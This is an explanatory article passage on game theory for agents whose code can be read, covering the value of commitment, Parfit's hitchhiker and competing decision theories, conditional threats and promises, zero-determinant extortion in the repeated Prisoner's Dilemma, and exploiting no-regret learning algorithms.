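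A leader must therefore randomize to beat all of its Nash payoffs by as much as possible. In the commitment game, committing to R gives the leader more than its equilibrium payoff, but the best commitment sometimes plays L. In Chicken, the best commitment is to go straight. The result, (1, 4), is already an equilibrium when nobody reads, so being read only determines which of the game's three equilibria the players reach.

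### How much commitment can be worth

Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*, measure the leader's gain by dividing its payoff with commitment by its payoff without. In the commitment game, this ratio is 2 when the leader commits to a single move and 7/3 when it commits to a lottery. The ratio has no upper limit, even in games with two moves on each side. Letchford proves this in his thesis with a game like the following, where ε is a small positive number.

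| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, ε | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 − ε |

The read party prefers A by ε whatever the reader plays. Without access to the code, the reader therefore expects A and plays Left, and the read party gets ε. If the reader can read the code, the read party can commit to B, so the reader plays Right and the read party gets 1 − ε. With ε at 0.01, that is 99 times as much, and the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks toward 0. The reader gets 1 in both cases.

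Being able to use lotteries can matter just as much. If 2ε replaces 1 − ε in the table, committing to B gives the read party only 0.02 when ε is 0.01. If it instead commits to playing B slightly more than half the time, the reader still plays Right and the read party gets almost 0.51.

These ratios depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to all of the read party's payoffs doesn't change how anyone should play, but it reduces the ratio of 99 to about 2. The absolute gain is more informative. In the first game, commitment moves the read party from near the bottom of its payoff range to near the top.

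In games with more structure, the gain can be limited. Letchford studies routing games, in which each player sends one unit of traffic through a network and a link's cost to each user is proportional to its number of users. With *n* players, commitment can reduce a player's cost by a factor of at most *n*, and some games reach this limit. Even with commitment, a player's cost can't fall below that of its cheapest route through an otherwise empty network. Without commitment, the player can still take that route, which costs at most *n* times as much even if everyone else uses every link on it. Leading can therefore at most halve the cost in a two-player routing game.

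### When the reader gains too

The reader gains from the read party's commitment in some games, although it lost in the commitment game and broke even in Letchford's game. In the trust game, the reader trusts a read party that commits to cooperating, and both get 20 instead of 0. Kovařík and colleagues use the term *generalised trust game* for any game in which both players do better when the read party commits to its best single move than in any Nash equilibrium.

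The reader's gain in the trust game depends on the read party not using a lottery. If the reader can see the lottery's odds but not its outcome, the read party can cooperate with probability 5/6, which is just enough to make trusting worthwhile. The read party then averages 33⅓, while the reader averages 0, the same as if it had walked out. If the reader can also see the outcome, it will not trust a program that is about to defect, so the read party does best to cooperate every time.

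The reader can also gain when the two sides mainly need to coordinate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but hunting hares is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Kovařík and colleagues note that giving the reader a small reward for reading removes this worse equilibrium. The read party commits to hunting the stag, and the reader does the same.

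The Traveler's Dilemma is a more extreme case. In a common version, two travellers each claim between 2 and 100 for lost luggage. The airline pays both the lower claim, and if the claims differ, it adds 2 for the lower claimant and subtracts 2 for the other. Each traveller does best by claiming 1 less than the other, down to the minimum of 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. If the read party commits to claiming 100, the reader's best response is 99, which gives the reader 101 and the read party 97. Leonardos and Melolidakis find that the best lottery to commit to also brings the pair close to its best joint outcome, and that this is close to how people play in experiments.

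When two firms compete, either the reader or the firm being read can earn more. Suppose first that the firms choose quantities of the same product, production costs nothing, and the market price is 12 minus the total quantity. If neither firm reads the other's code, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If one firm's code is readable and produces *q* units, the reader's best response is (12 − *q*)/2 units. The read firm then earns *q*(12 − *q*)/2, which is highest at 6 units. The reader produces 3 units and the price is 3, so the read firm earns 18 and the reader earns 9.

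Now suppose the firms choose prices. Each sells 4 units if the prices are equal, and one unit moves to the cheaper firm for every 1 of difference in price. If neither firm reads, each charges 4 and earns 16. If the read firm commits to a price of *p*, the reader charges (4 + *p*)/2, and the read firm again earns *p*(12 − *p*)/2, so it charges 6. The reader then charges 5 and sells 5 units, while the read firm sells 3.

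| The firms choose | Neither reads: each earns | Reader earns | Read firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| Prices | 16 | 25 | 18 |

The firm whose code is read gains equally under quantity and price competition. The reader loses under quantity competition because the read firm produces more, which leaves the reader a smaller market. The reader gains under price competition because the read firm raises its price, which drives customers to the reader.

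*Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) shows that the follower in a symmetric game always earns either more than the leader or less than it would have earned if neither had led. This holds when the game has a unique symmetric Nash equilibrium and a best-responding player's payoff only rises or only falls as the other player's choice increases.

In the price example, the follower does better than the leader because its rival charges more. The follower, which reads the leader's code, earns the most any firm can against a price of 6. The leader earns at most what a firm can earn against a price of 5, which is less because a firm always does better against a higher-priced rival.

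In an earlier report with the same title, von Stengel (2003) concludes that in such games either both players want to move first or both want to move second. When firms that compete on quantity decide whether to publish their code, each therefore wants to be the one that publishes. When they compete on price, each would rather wait for the other to publish, even though both firms do better if one publishes than if neither does.

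The two parties' gains can also come at someone else's expense. In *Commitment in first-price auctions*, Xu and Ligett study sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. One bidder, the leader, publicly commits to a lottery over bids before the others bid, and everyone knows how much the item is worth to each bidder. If the item is worth more to the leader than to the second-strongest follower, the leader and the strongest follower gain equally from the commitment. The item would have gone to the bidder who values it most even without the commitment, so their gains come out of the seller's revenue.

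## Parfit's hitchhiker and trust through being read

Philosophers have long argued about a case with the same structure as the trust game. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver is a stranger, and he promises her a large reward for driving him home, but he can't pay until they arrive. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. The stranger can tell, and she leaves him in the desert for the night.

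Later versions raise the stakes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the traveller is dying in the desert, and death would cost him the equivalent of $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 and detects lies with 99% accuracy. In the version on the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* page, the driver and the traveller are both perfectly selfish, and the driver is an expert at reading faces.

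The driver is the reader and the traveller is the one being read. Driving the traveller corresponds to trusting, leaving him to walking out, and his paying to cooperating. With the trust game's payoffs, each gets 20 if she drives him and he pays. If she drives him and he doesn't pay, the driver gets -100 and the traveller gets 100. Both get 0 if she leaves him.

The amounts would differ for a desert trip, but the order of preference is the same. The driver likes a paid trip best and an unpaid one least. The traveller likes a free trip best and being left in the desert least. If the driver can't read the traveller, she leaves him in the desert.

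### Choosing a program and choosing an act

Whether paying is a good idea depends on when the traveller asks. Before the driver looks at him, he is choosing what kind of program to be, and her decision depends on his choice. After the trip, she has already driven him, so he is only deciding whether to keep his money.

| Traveller's payoff | Pay | Don't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing a program, before the driver reads it** | 20 | 0 |
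| **Choosing an act, after the trip** | 20 | 100 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for situations like this, where each choice in a series seems to fit a person's concerns but the series as a whole serves those concerns badly.

If the traveller is a piece of software, its programmer chooses the program and nobody chooses the act separately. After the trip the program simply runs, and it pays if its code makes it pay. (This assumes that the driver read the code that actually runs.)

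A human traveller has to make both choices himself. Parfit considers the objection that the man could decide in the desert to keep his promise, since that decision would get him home. He replies, "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." The man knows that he never acts against his own interests and that paying will be against them, so he can sincerely decide to pay only if he has already become a different kind of person.

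### The argument for paying

The case for paying after the trip has three premises:

- Travellers who would pay get a lift, and travellers who wouldn't pay are left behind.
- It is therefore rational to be a traveller who would pay.
- If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

If all of this is true, it is rational to pay even though paying brings the traveller nothing more.

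Whether only payers get a lift depends on how well the driver can read people. Parfit points out that it would be better still to look trustworthy and cheat whenever cheating is safe. He recounts in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) that the philosopher David Gauthier answered this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) by arguing that people are too "translucent" for such deceit, meaning that they sometimes can't hide their true intentions when they negotiate.

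Partial transparency can be enough to make being a payer worthwhile. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, suppose the driver judges both honest and dishonest travellers correctly with probability *a* and acts on her judgement. A traveller who would pay gains 999,000*a* on average, and one who wouldn't gains 1,000,000(1 − *a*). Being a payer is better once *a* exceeds about 50.03%, because the fare is small compared with the value of the rescue.

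The claim that it is rational to be a payer is the least disputed. Parfit accepts it, although he thinks that someone who never acts against his own interests might need a hypnotist to make him a payer, and might then have to forget why he hired one. A programmer doesn't have this difficulty, because he can write a program that pays.

Most of the dispute is about whether it is rational to act on a disposition just because it was rational to acquire it. Parfit's first counterexample is a robbery, adapted from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but Parfit thinks the man's actions under its influence are not. He calls this "rational irrationality".

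Gauthier objected that the crazy behaviour does some good, because it convinces the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit then changed the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. In this version, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and this does no good. If acting on a useful disposition were always rational, burning them would be rational too.

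In a second counterexample, two people live on a desert island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, which lets him enslave the other. The victim frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and the bomber can see that he has changed. Then the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless the victim gives him a coconut. The victim ignores the threat and both die. Parfit concludes that it was rational for the victim to change, but irrational for him to refuse to hand over the coconut.

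Gauthier's principle can be weakened to avoid this result, and Parfit considers several versions. They have different implications for the traveller:

| Acting on a disposition is rational if | Traveller after the trip | Islander asked for the coconut |
|---|---|---|
| he had good reason to acquire it | Pays | Refuses and dies |
| he still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better | Pays | Hands it over |
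| he has reason to believe that having it now makes his life go better | Doesn't pay | Hands it over |

Gauthier moved from the version in the top row to the one in the middle, under which the traveller still has to pay, because he would be in the desert if he hadn't been someone who pays. But suppose the islander's habit of ignoring threats had once saved his life. Acquiring the habit would have made his life go better on the whole, so he would again have to refuse the coconut and die. Parfit thinks Gauthier would have to retreat to the version in the bottom row, under which the traveller needs to pay only if being trustworthy is still useful to him when payment is due, for example because he is already trying to arrange another lift.

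Parfit also argues that the benefit of a useful policy doesn't depend on the acts it leads to. The traveller gets his lift because he intends to pay, and paying is an unwelcome side effect of that intention. This is convincing for people, who can intend to do something and then not do it, but less so when the driver reads code. If she can work out exactly what the program will do after the trip, no program can get the lift and then not pay. Paying is still no use to the traveller once he is home, but it is no longer an accidental side effect of what got him there.

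### Positions on whether to pay

In causal decision theory, an act is rational if it causes the best results. Paying after the trip costs $1,000 and causes nothing good, so a causal decision theorist keeps the money. The same person would sign a binding contract in the desert, because signing it would cause the driver to help. Evidential decision theorists, who choose the act that would be the best news about the world, also refuse to pay, because a traveller who already knows he is safe would learn from paying only that he is $1,000 poorer.

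Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a flaw in causal decision theory, because its followers would change how they make future decisions if they could, whereas a correct theory should recommend its own use. They report that some causal decision theorists, such as Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the result and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. Parfit answers a similar complaint about the self-interest theory by arguing that a theory can be true even if people would be better off not believing it.

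Gauthier holds that the traveller should pay. On his view, known as constrained maximisation, a rational person keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others who are disposed to do the same, even when breaking one would benefit them more. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, summarises the argument in two steps. First, having this disposition gives a person the highest practically attainable utility in dealings with such people. Second, it is rational for someone who has the disposition to act on it.

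Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, develops the view with a story adapted from Hume. Two farmers would both do better if they harvested together, but one farmer's crops ripen a week before the other's. The farmer with the earlier crops is about to retire to Florida and will have no reason to return the favour. If he judges every act by its consequences from that moment on, he can't sincerely promise to help, so each farmer harvests alone. Gauthier concludes that the farmer has the wrong account of his reasons, because it is supposed to serve his aims but leaves him worse off.

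Gauthier's test for whether someone should keep a promise is whether keeping it leaves them better off than if they had never made it. A traveller who pays $1,000 for his life easily passes. Someone who offers $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50 should still pay the $100 if the object is worth more than that to him, because he is better off than if he had made no offer. If keeping a promise would leave someone worse off than never having made it, the promise was foolish and they may break it.

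The toxin puzzle, which Gauthier takes from Gregory Kavka, is a harder test of this view. A wealthy scholar who is very good at detecting intentions will pay someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day of misery but no lasting harm. The scholar pays at midnight, whether or not the person later drinks the toxin. Kavka thinks that drinking it can't be rational, so a rational person can't intend to do it. Gauthier thinks it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He argues that if it would be worth spending a night strapped to a couch with a tube that delivers the toxin in the morning, it must be rational to drink the toxin without being strapped down.

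Under Gauthier's test, the traveller should pay for his lift, because he is still better off than if he had promised nothing. Carrying out a threat normally fails the test, because someone who has to do so is worse off than if he had never made the threat. By this standard, a driver in Chicken who threatened to go straight should swerve if the other car keeps coming. Gauthier recognises that this conflicts with his own earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

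Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice also supports sticking to a plan. In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, McClennen (1990) contrasts the resolute person with a "sophisticated" one, who predicts what he will want to do later and plans around it. A sophisticated person may pay someone a modest fee to do what he could have done himself for free. In the desert, he might hire someone to make sure that he pays the driver, which costs him $1,000 plus the fee. A resolute traveller pays the driver without hiring anyone, so he saves the fee.

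According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a resolute plan must be defensible both when the person makes it and when the time comes to act on it. The defence is that coordinating over time saves resources that the person values at both times. This defence is weaker in the hitchhiker's case than McClennen needs. After the trip, the traveller has the benefit of coordinating whether or not he pays, so that benefit doesn't give him a reason to pay unless he already thinks of the plan as a whole.

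Yudkowsky and Soares try to remove the conflict between the two choices. In functional decision theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. They compare an agent and an accurate prediction of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum without affecting each other. The traveller therefore considers getting the lift and then keeping the money only to the extent that the driver makes mistakes. He compares paying and probably getting a lift with not paying and probably dying, and he pays.

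Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for this. If it is rational to bind oneself in advance, it should also be rational to act as if one had. A rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, yet some agents would pay not to find out that they had already received the benefit. Agents who pay the driver also do better on average. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the last argument the most important.

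Functional decision theory requires agents to reason about what would happen if a fixed function had a different output, which its proponents acknowledge is a problem. Such an output is logically impossible, like a different answer to a particular sum, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about it. Schwarz published his referee report on the paper in *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why he thinks the theory is wrong and why it has had trouble gaining acceptance in academic philosophy.

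A causal decision theorist can also object to the comparison of averages, because among travellers who arrive safely, those who keep the money are $1,000 richer than those who pay. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that very few travellers who would keep the money arrive. Both claims are true. The average over everyone who meets the driver is the right figure for someone writing a program, but the two sides disagree about whether it is also the right figure for someone who has already arrived.

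### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969, has a predictor instead of a driver. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time, so taking only the opaque box yields $990,000 on average, and taking both yields $11,000. Causal decision theorists take both, because the predictor has already left and their choice can't change what is in the boxes.

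In Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is exactly the hitchhiker's problem. In each case, the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 only if someone else predicts that he will give up $1,000 after getting it. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the difference comes from the stories, since cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life.

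Defenders of taking both boxes often say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. A predictor could indeed reward people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and this wouldn't make alphabetical choice rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people decide, not how they reach the decision, and that anyone can get the money by predictably taking one box.

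### When the driver has her own interests

The driver has payoffs, unlike Newcomb's predictor, which follows a fixed rule and has nothing to gain or lose. Her response therefore depends on whether the trip is worth making, and she doesn't need to be certain that the traveller will pay.

Suppose the driver can read the probability that the traveller will pay but not the outcome, because his program makes its random choice after the trip, when she can no longer respond. Driving is worthwhile for her as long as he pays with probability at least 5/6, so a traveller who was certain to pay can switch to paying 99% of the time and she will still drive. Kovařík and colleagues use this step to show how the traveller's promise unravels until the driver gains nothing.

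| Probability of paying | Driver's response | Driver gets | Traveller gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive | 20 | 20 |
| 0.99 | Drive | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| 0.9 | Drive | 8 | 28 |
| 5/6 | Drive | 0 | 33.3 |
| 0.8 | Leave | 0 | 0 |

If the traveller pays with probability 5/6, the driver is indifferent between giving the ride and refusing, so a careful traveller pays slightly more often. Randomizing also lowers the joint profit. In the trust game, the parties make 40 between them only when the read party cooperates, so cooperating with probability 5/6 reduces their average joint profit from 40 to 33.3.

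The traveller gains from this because he leads. The lottery only lowers his average payment when the fare is fixed, and he doesn't need it if he can choose the fare. Suppose the trip costs the driver $200. Paying her $1,000 with probability 1/5 gives her the same average as paying her $200 for certain, and both leave her with no profit. A traveller whose code is read and who can make the driver a final offer will offer her as little as she would accept.

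The driver does better if she can read the result of the traveller's random draw, as when he tosses a coin before they meet and his face shows how it landed. He then does best to pay with certainty.

Her program could also be stricter and refuse to drive anyone who is less than certain to pay. If the traveller expects this, his best program always pays, and (20, 20) is then stable even though she reads only the lottery. Every probability of paying from 5/6 to 1 is stable for some program of hers, because driving is her best response and the traveller gets more than his security level of 0.

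This strictness has the same weakness as the threat to crash in Chicken, because the driver gives up an expected payoff of 8 when she turns away a traveller who pays nine times in ten. Parfit describes people who make this kind of threat work by refusing to cooperate unless they get the largest share. But he assumes that everyone is transparent, and here the traveller can't read the driver. If the driver requires only that the trip is worth making, the prediction is that the traveller pays with probability 5/6.

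### Why the driver gains and the commitment game's reader loses

A reader that best-responds gets the highest payoff available against whatever the read party does. Reading the other side's code therefore benefits the reader exactly when the read party's commitment allows a higher payoff than that party's play did without reading. When the read party commits to a single move, reading raises the reader's payoff from 0 to 20 in the trust game and lowers it from 2 to 1 in the commitment game.

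In both games, the player whose code is read commits to a move that it would abandon if the reader's move were fixed. The traveller would rather keep the money, and the column player in the commitment game would rather play L. The driver gains from the traveller's commitment because she would otherwise leave him behind, whereas the reader in the commitment game loses because its best outcome depended on the column player choosing L. The 5/6 lottery is an intermediate case, because it removes just enough of the traveller's temptation to get him home.

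## Code that responds to the reader's moves

Parfit's traveller moves after the driver, but his code only has to determine whether he pays if she drives him. In other games the reader has several possible moves, and the other player's program must specify a reply to each. A fixed set of replies can earn more than any single fixed move if the program commits to them. A program that instead computes its best reply to each move makes the reader the leader.

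### Dividing ten units

In an ultimatum game over 10 units, the reader proposes a split in whole numbers, and the read party's program accepts or rejects it. If the program rejects it, both parties get 0.

| Read party's code | Reader's best offer | Reader gets | Read party gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepts any positive offer** | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| **Refuses anything below 5** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Refuses anything below 9** | 9 | 1 | 9 |

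In every row, the reader sees the whole program and then makes the offer that earns it the most, yet its payoff ranges from 1 to 9. The payoff depends on which side leads, meaning whose behaviour the other side must take as given. A reader that faces code demanding 9 can only look for the best offer the code will accept, so the code leads. Code that accepts any positive offer takes the reader's offer as given, so the reader leads.

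A program can end up in the top row without a rule about small offers. It only has to choose whichever of accepting or rejecting gives it the higher payoff each time an offer arrives. This is a best response to every offer already made, and the program earns 1.

Demanding 10 would be a mistake, because the reader would then get 0 whatever it offered. Demanding 9 can also be a mistake if some of the other parties don't read the code. Suppose a share *r* read it and the rest offer 5. Code that demands 9 averages 9*r*, while code that demands 5 gets 5 from everyone, so demanding 9 is better only if *r* is above 5/9.

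The split (9, 1) can also be stable, because the reader might submit a program that offers 1 no matter what code it reads. That program has the same weakness as always going straight in Chicken.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with the reader moving first

When both sides move at once and only one can read the other's code, mutual defection is the only stable outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the reader instead moves first, the other side's program sees that move, though still not the reader's code. A program that picks its best reply defects whatever the reader does, so the reader defects too and both get 0.

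If the program cooperates when the reader cooperates and defects when the reader defects, the reader chooses between 2 and 0. It therefore cooperates, and both get 2. This outcome is stable if the reader's program defects against any code that won't return cooperation. That response is credible because defecting is the reader's best move against such code. Without randomising, the side whose code is read can't do better, because the only outcome that is better for it requires the reader to cooperate with code that is going to defect.

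The read party can do better still with a program that reciprocates cooperation with probability *q*. The reader then expects 2*q* − (1 − *q*), or 3*q* − 1, from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it is willing to cooperate as long as *q* is at least 1/3. If it cooperates, the read party's expected payoff is 2*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − *q*.

| Probability of returning cooperation | Reader's move | Reader gets | Read party gets |
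|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| 2/3 | Cooperate | 1 | 7/3 |
| 1/3 | Cooperate | 0 | 8/3 |
| 0 | Defect | 0 | 0 |

At 1/3 the reader is just willing to cooperate, and the read party gets 8/3. Like the hitchhiker, a careful read party would choose slightly more than 1/3. The lottery helps only if the reader can't see its outcome in advance.

### Threats and promises

A conditional commitment fixes a reply to each move the other side might make. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer's *Commitment and Extortion* (2007) builds a theory of such commitments on Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which treats strategy as the "exploitation of potential force". The paper distinguishes threats, which are meant to deter and not to be carried out, from promises, which are meant to be kept.

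In the division game, the read party only has to commit to a threat to refuse 8, because it would accept 9 anyway. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the reader moving first, it only has to commit to a promise to return cooperation, because it would defect against a defector anyway. The read party never has to carry out a successful threat, but it gives up a payoff of 1 each time it keeps the promise.

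Harrenstein and colleagues illustrate a threat with the following game. As before, the reader chooses the row and its payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Left is better for the read party in both rows, so without commitment the result is (2, 2). Committing to Left changes nothing, and committing to Right gives the read party only 1. The best lottery to commit to plays Right a quarter of the time and gives the read party 2.5. But if its code plays Right when the reader plays Top, and Left otherwise, the reader gets 0 from Top and 1 from Bottom, so the reader plays Bottom and the read party gets 3.

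The usual objection is that when the reader plays Top, the party whose code is read would rather play Left and get 2 than carry out its threat and get 0. Harrenstein and colleagues accept this for someone who decides during the game. But they point out that nobody can reprogram a software agent during play, and they treat this as a commitment that strengthens the agent's position.

They also give a procedure for finding the best conditional commitment in a two-player game. It starts from the outcome the committing party likes best. The code produces that outcome if the reader makes the matching move, and answers any other move with the reply that gives the reader the least. If no other move then gives the reader more than the target outcome, the search ends. Otherwise it tries the committing party's next-best outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the search first tries the outcome that gives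 the committing party 3, which fails because the reader would get -1 and can get 0 by defecting. It then tries mutual cooperation, which works. Harrenstein and colleagues call the result an extortion, although it hardly looks like one here, since the code returns cooperation for cooperation.

Two conditional commitments can contradict each other. If one player commits to Top exactly when the other plays Left, and the other commits to Right exactly when the first plays Top, no pair of moves satisfies both commitments. When only one player can read the other's code, this problem doesn't arise because the code is fixed first, then the reader moves, and then the code responds.

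Harrenstein and colleagues prove that in two-player games, a player never does worse by making a conditional commitment first than by letting the other player commit first. Even in rock-paper-scissors, a program that sees the other player's move before replying always wins. With three players, committing first can be worse, because an early commitment can give the second player a way to threaten the third.

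### Repeated play against code that adapts

Many programs adjust to what has worked well in the past. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows how a player with a fixed rule can take advantage of this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the game used here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Suppose the reader cooperates with probability 3/5 after each round in which the program it reads cooperated, and defects after each round in which that program defected. If the program cooperates in a share *y* of the rounds, the reader cooperates in a share 0.6*y*. The program averages 3 × 0.6*y* − *y* = 0.8*y* per round, and the reader averages 3*y* − 0.6*y* = 2.4*y*.

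The reader therefore gets three times as much as the program, whatever the program does. The program can raise its payoff only by cooperating more, which raises the reader's payoff by three times as much. A program that keeps adjusting towards higher payoffs ends up cooperating in every round and gets 0.8, while the reader gets 2.4.

Press and Dyson call the ratio of 3 the extortion factor. At a factor of 1 the rule is tit for tat, which always returns the other side's last move, and both players can get 2. With a factor of χ, the extortioner gets at most 8χ/(1 + 3χ) in this game. As χ grows, this approaches 8/3, which is also the most that the player whose code is read can get by moving second in a single round. The two numbers agree because the extortioner makes the same promise as in the single round, and its probability of returning cooperation falls towards 1/3 as χ grows.

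The general result comes from a formula in which any weighted sum of the two players' long-run payoffs is proportional to a determinant. Each player alone controls one column of the determinant. A player who chooses that column to make the determinant zero forces a fixed linear relation between the payoffs, which is why these rules are called zero-determinant strategies. The algebra applies to every repeated game with two moves per player, although in some cases the strategy would require probabilities below 0 or above 1. Press and Dyson also prove that remembering more than the last round gives a player no advantage against an opponent who remembers only that round.

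Another rule of this kind lets the reader set the program's average payoff. If the reader cooperates with probability *b* after the program defects and *b* + 1/3 after it cooperates, the program averages 3*b* whatever it does. By varying *b* slowly, the reader could reward any pattern in the program's behaviour and so train the program.

Press and Dyson tested extortion on simulated players that took small steps towards higher payoffs. They used the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, under which mutual cooperation gives each side 3. With an extortion factor of 5, every run ended with the extortioner at its maximum of 3.94 and the adapting player at 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens.

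An adapting player that recognises the extortion can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both sides, in the hope that the extortioner will relent. This turns the repeated game into an ultimatum game. Refusing is pointless if the extortioner has set a fixed rule running and will not respond. With one-way reading, the reader can find out in advance whether committing to such a rule will work. It will if the other program adjusts its play towards higher payoffs for itself. If the program instead cooperates until the reader first defects and then defects forever, the reader's best plan is to cooperate throughout, and both get 2 per round.

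Extortion works less well in a population of players that copy success, because two extortioners who meet stop cooperating. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that such strategies evolve into less coercive ones, unless they have an informational advantage that lets them recognise each other. According to *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), the zero-determinant strategies that dominate evolving populations are generous and forgive defectors.

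### Learning algorithms that a reader can predict

Computer scientists commonly judge programs that learn from repeated play by their *regret*. This is the difference between what a program earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single move in every round, against the same sequence of moves by the other side. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other side does.

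The regret test treats the other side's moves as fixed, as a follower does. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against any move, so a no-regret program ends up almost always defecting. It would not even give in to an extortioner, since cooperating is worthwhile only because of how the extortioner will respond, and regret doesn't account for that response.

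In Chicken, a program that responds to the reader's moves learns to swerve if the reader always goes straight. The reader gets close to 4 per round and the program close to 1.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that against any no-regret algorithm, the reader can secure an average payoff as close as it likes to what it would get as a leader that commits to its best lottery, given enough rounds and a learner with no dominated moves. The reader plays that lottery in every round, adjusted very slightly so that the learner has a unique best response. To do this, the reader needs to know the learner's payoffs, which the code may well contain. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) studies the harder problem of a player who has to infer the payoffs from the learner's decisions.

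The reader can earn more than *V* by knowing the algorithm. Many common no-regret algorithms are *mean-based*, meaning they almost always play moves whose total payoff so far is at or near the best. One example is multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of moves that have done well. Deng and colleagues use a game like the following, in which the reader is again the row player.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
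|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | -2, -1 | -2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, -1 | -2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A reader that commits to one lottery can't get more than 0. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner plays Middle and the reader gets -2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives the reader a positive average payoff.

But suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the move with the best total so far. The reader plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner settles on Left, and the totals for Left, Middle and Right reach 50, -500 and 0. The reader then switches to Bottom. Left loses 1 per round, so after 50 rounds its total falls to 0 and the learner moves to Right. Middle earns 1 per round, but it started from -500 and doesn't catch up until the last round. The reader collects 2 in each of the remaining 450 rounds, for an average of 0.9 over the whole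 game. Real mean-based algorithms shift their probabilities gradually, so each switch takes them longer.

The learner has no regret at the end, because it earned 0 in total and would not have earned more by always playing Middle or always playing Right. But in the 450 rounds when it played Right, it would have earned 450 in total by playing Middle instead.

*Swap regret* measures this kind of loss by comparing each move the learner played with the move that would have done best in those same rounds. Deng and colleagues prove that the reader can't average more than *V* in the long run against an algorithm whose average swap regret goes to zero. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner if the learner has only two moves or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

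Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a no-swap-regret learner starts collecting fresh data when it changes moves. In the game above, it would learn almost at once that Middle beats Right, because Middle's poor record from the first half wouldn't count.

Hartline also warns that the protection can take a long time to take effect. Suppose the reader gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets 0.01 if it plays Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. A leader gets nothing in this game, because the learner prefers Right whenever the leader might play Up. But a learner whose swap regret is still 0.005 per round could play Left every time while the reader plays Up half of the time, which would give the reader 0.5 per round.

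### Which algorithm is safest to reveal

A party that must publish its learning algorithm often doesn't know what the reader wants. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) studies a learner that knows its own payoffs and commits to an algorithm. An opponent whose payoffs the learner doesn't know observes the algorithm and plays the best long-run response. In the paper, an algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm does at least as well against every possible opponent and clearly better against some.

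Every no-swap-regret algorithm passes this test. Multiplicative weights and other follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms fail it in some games, including one where the learner has only three moves. In those games, some other algorithm does at least as well for the learner, whatever the opponent wants.

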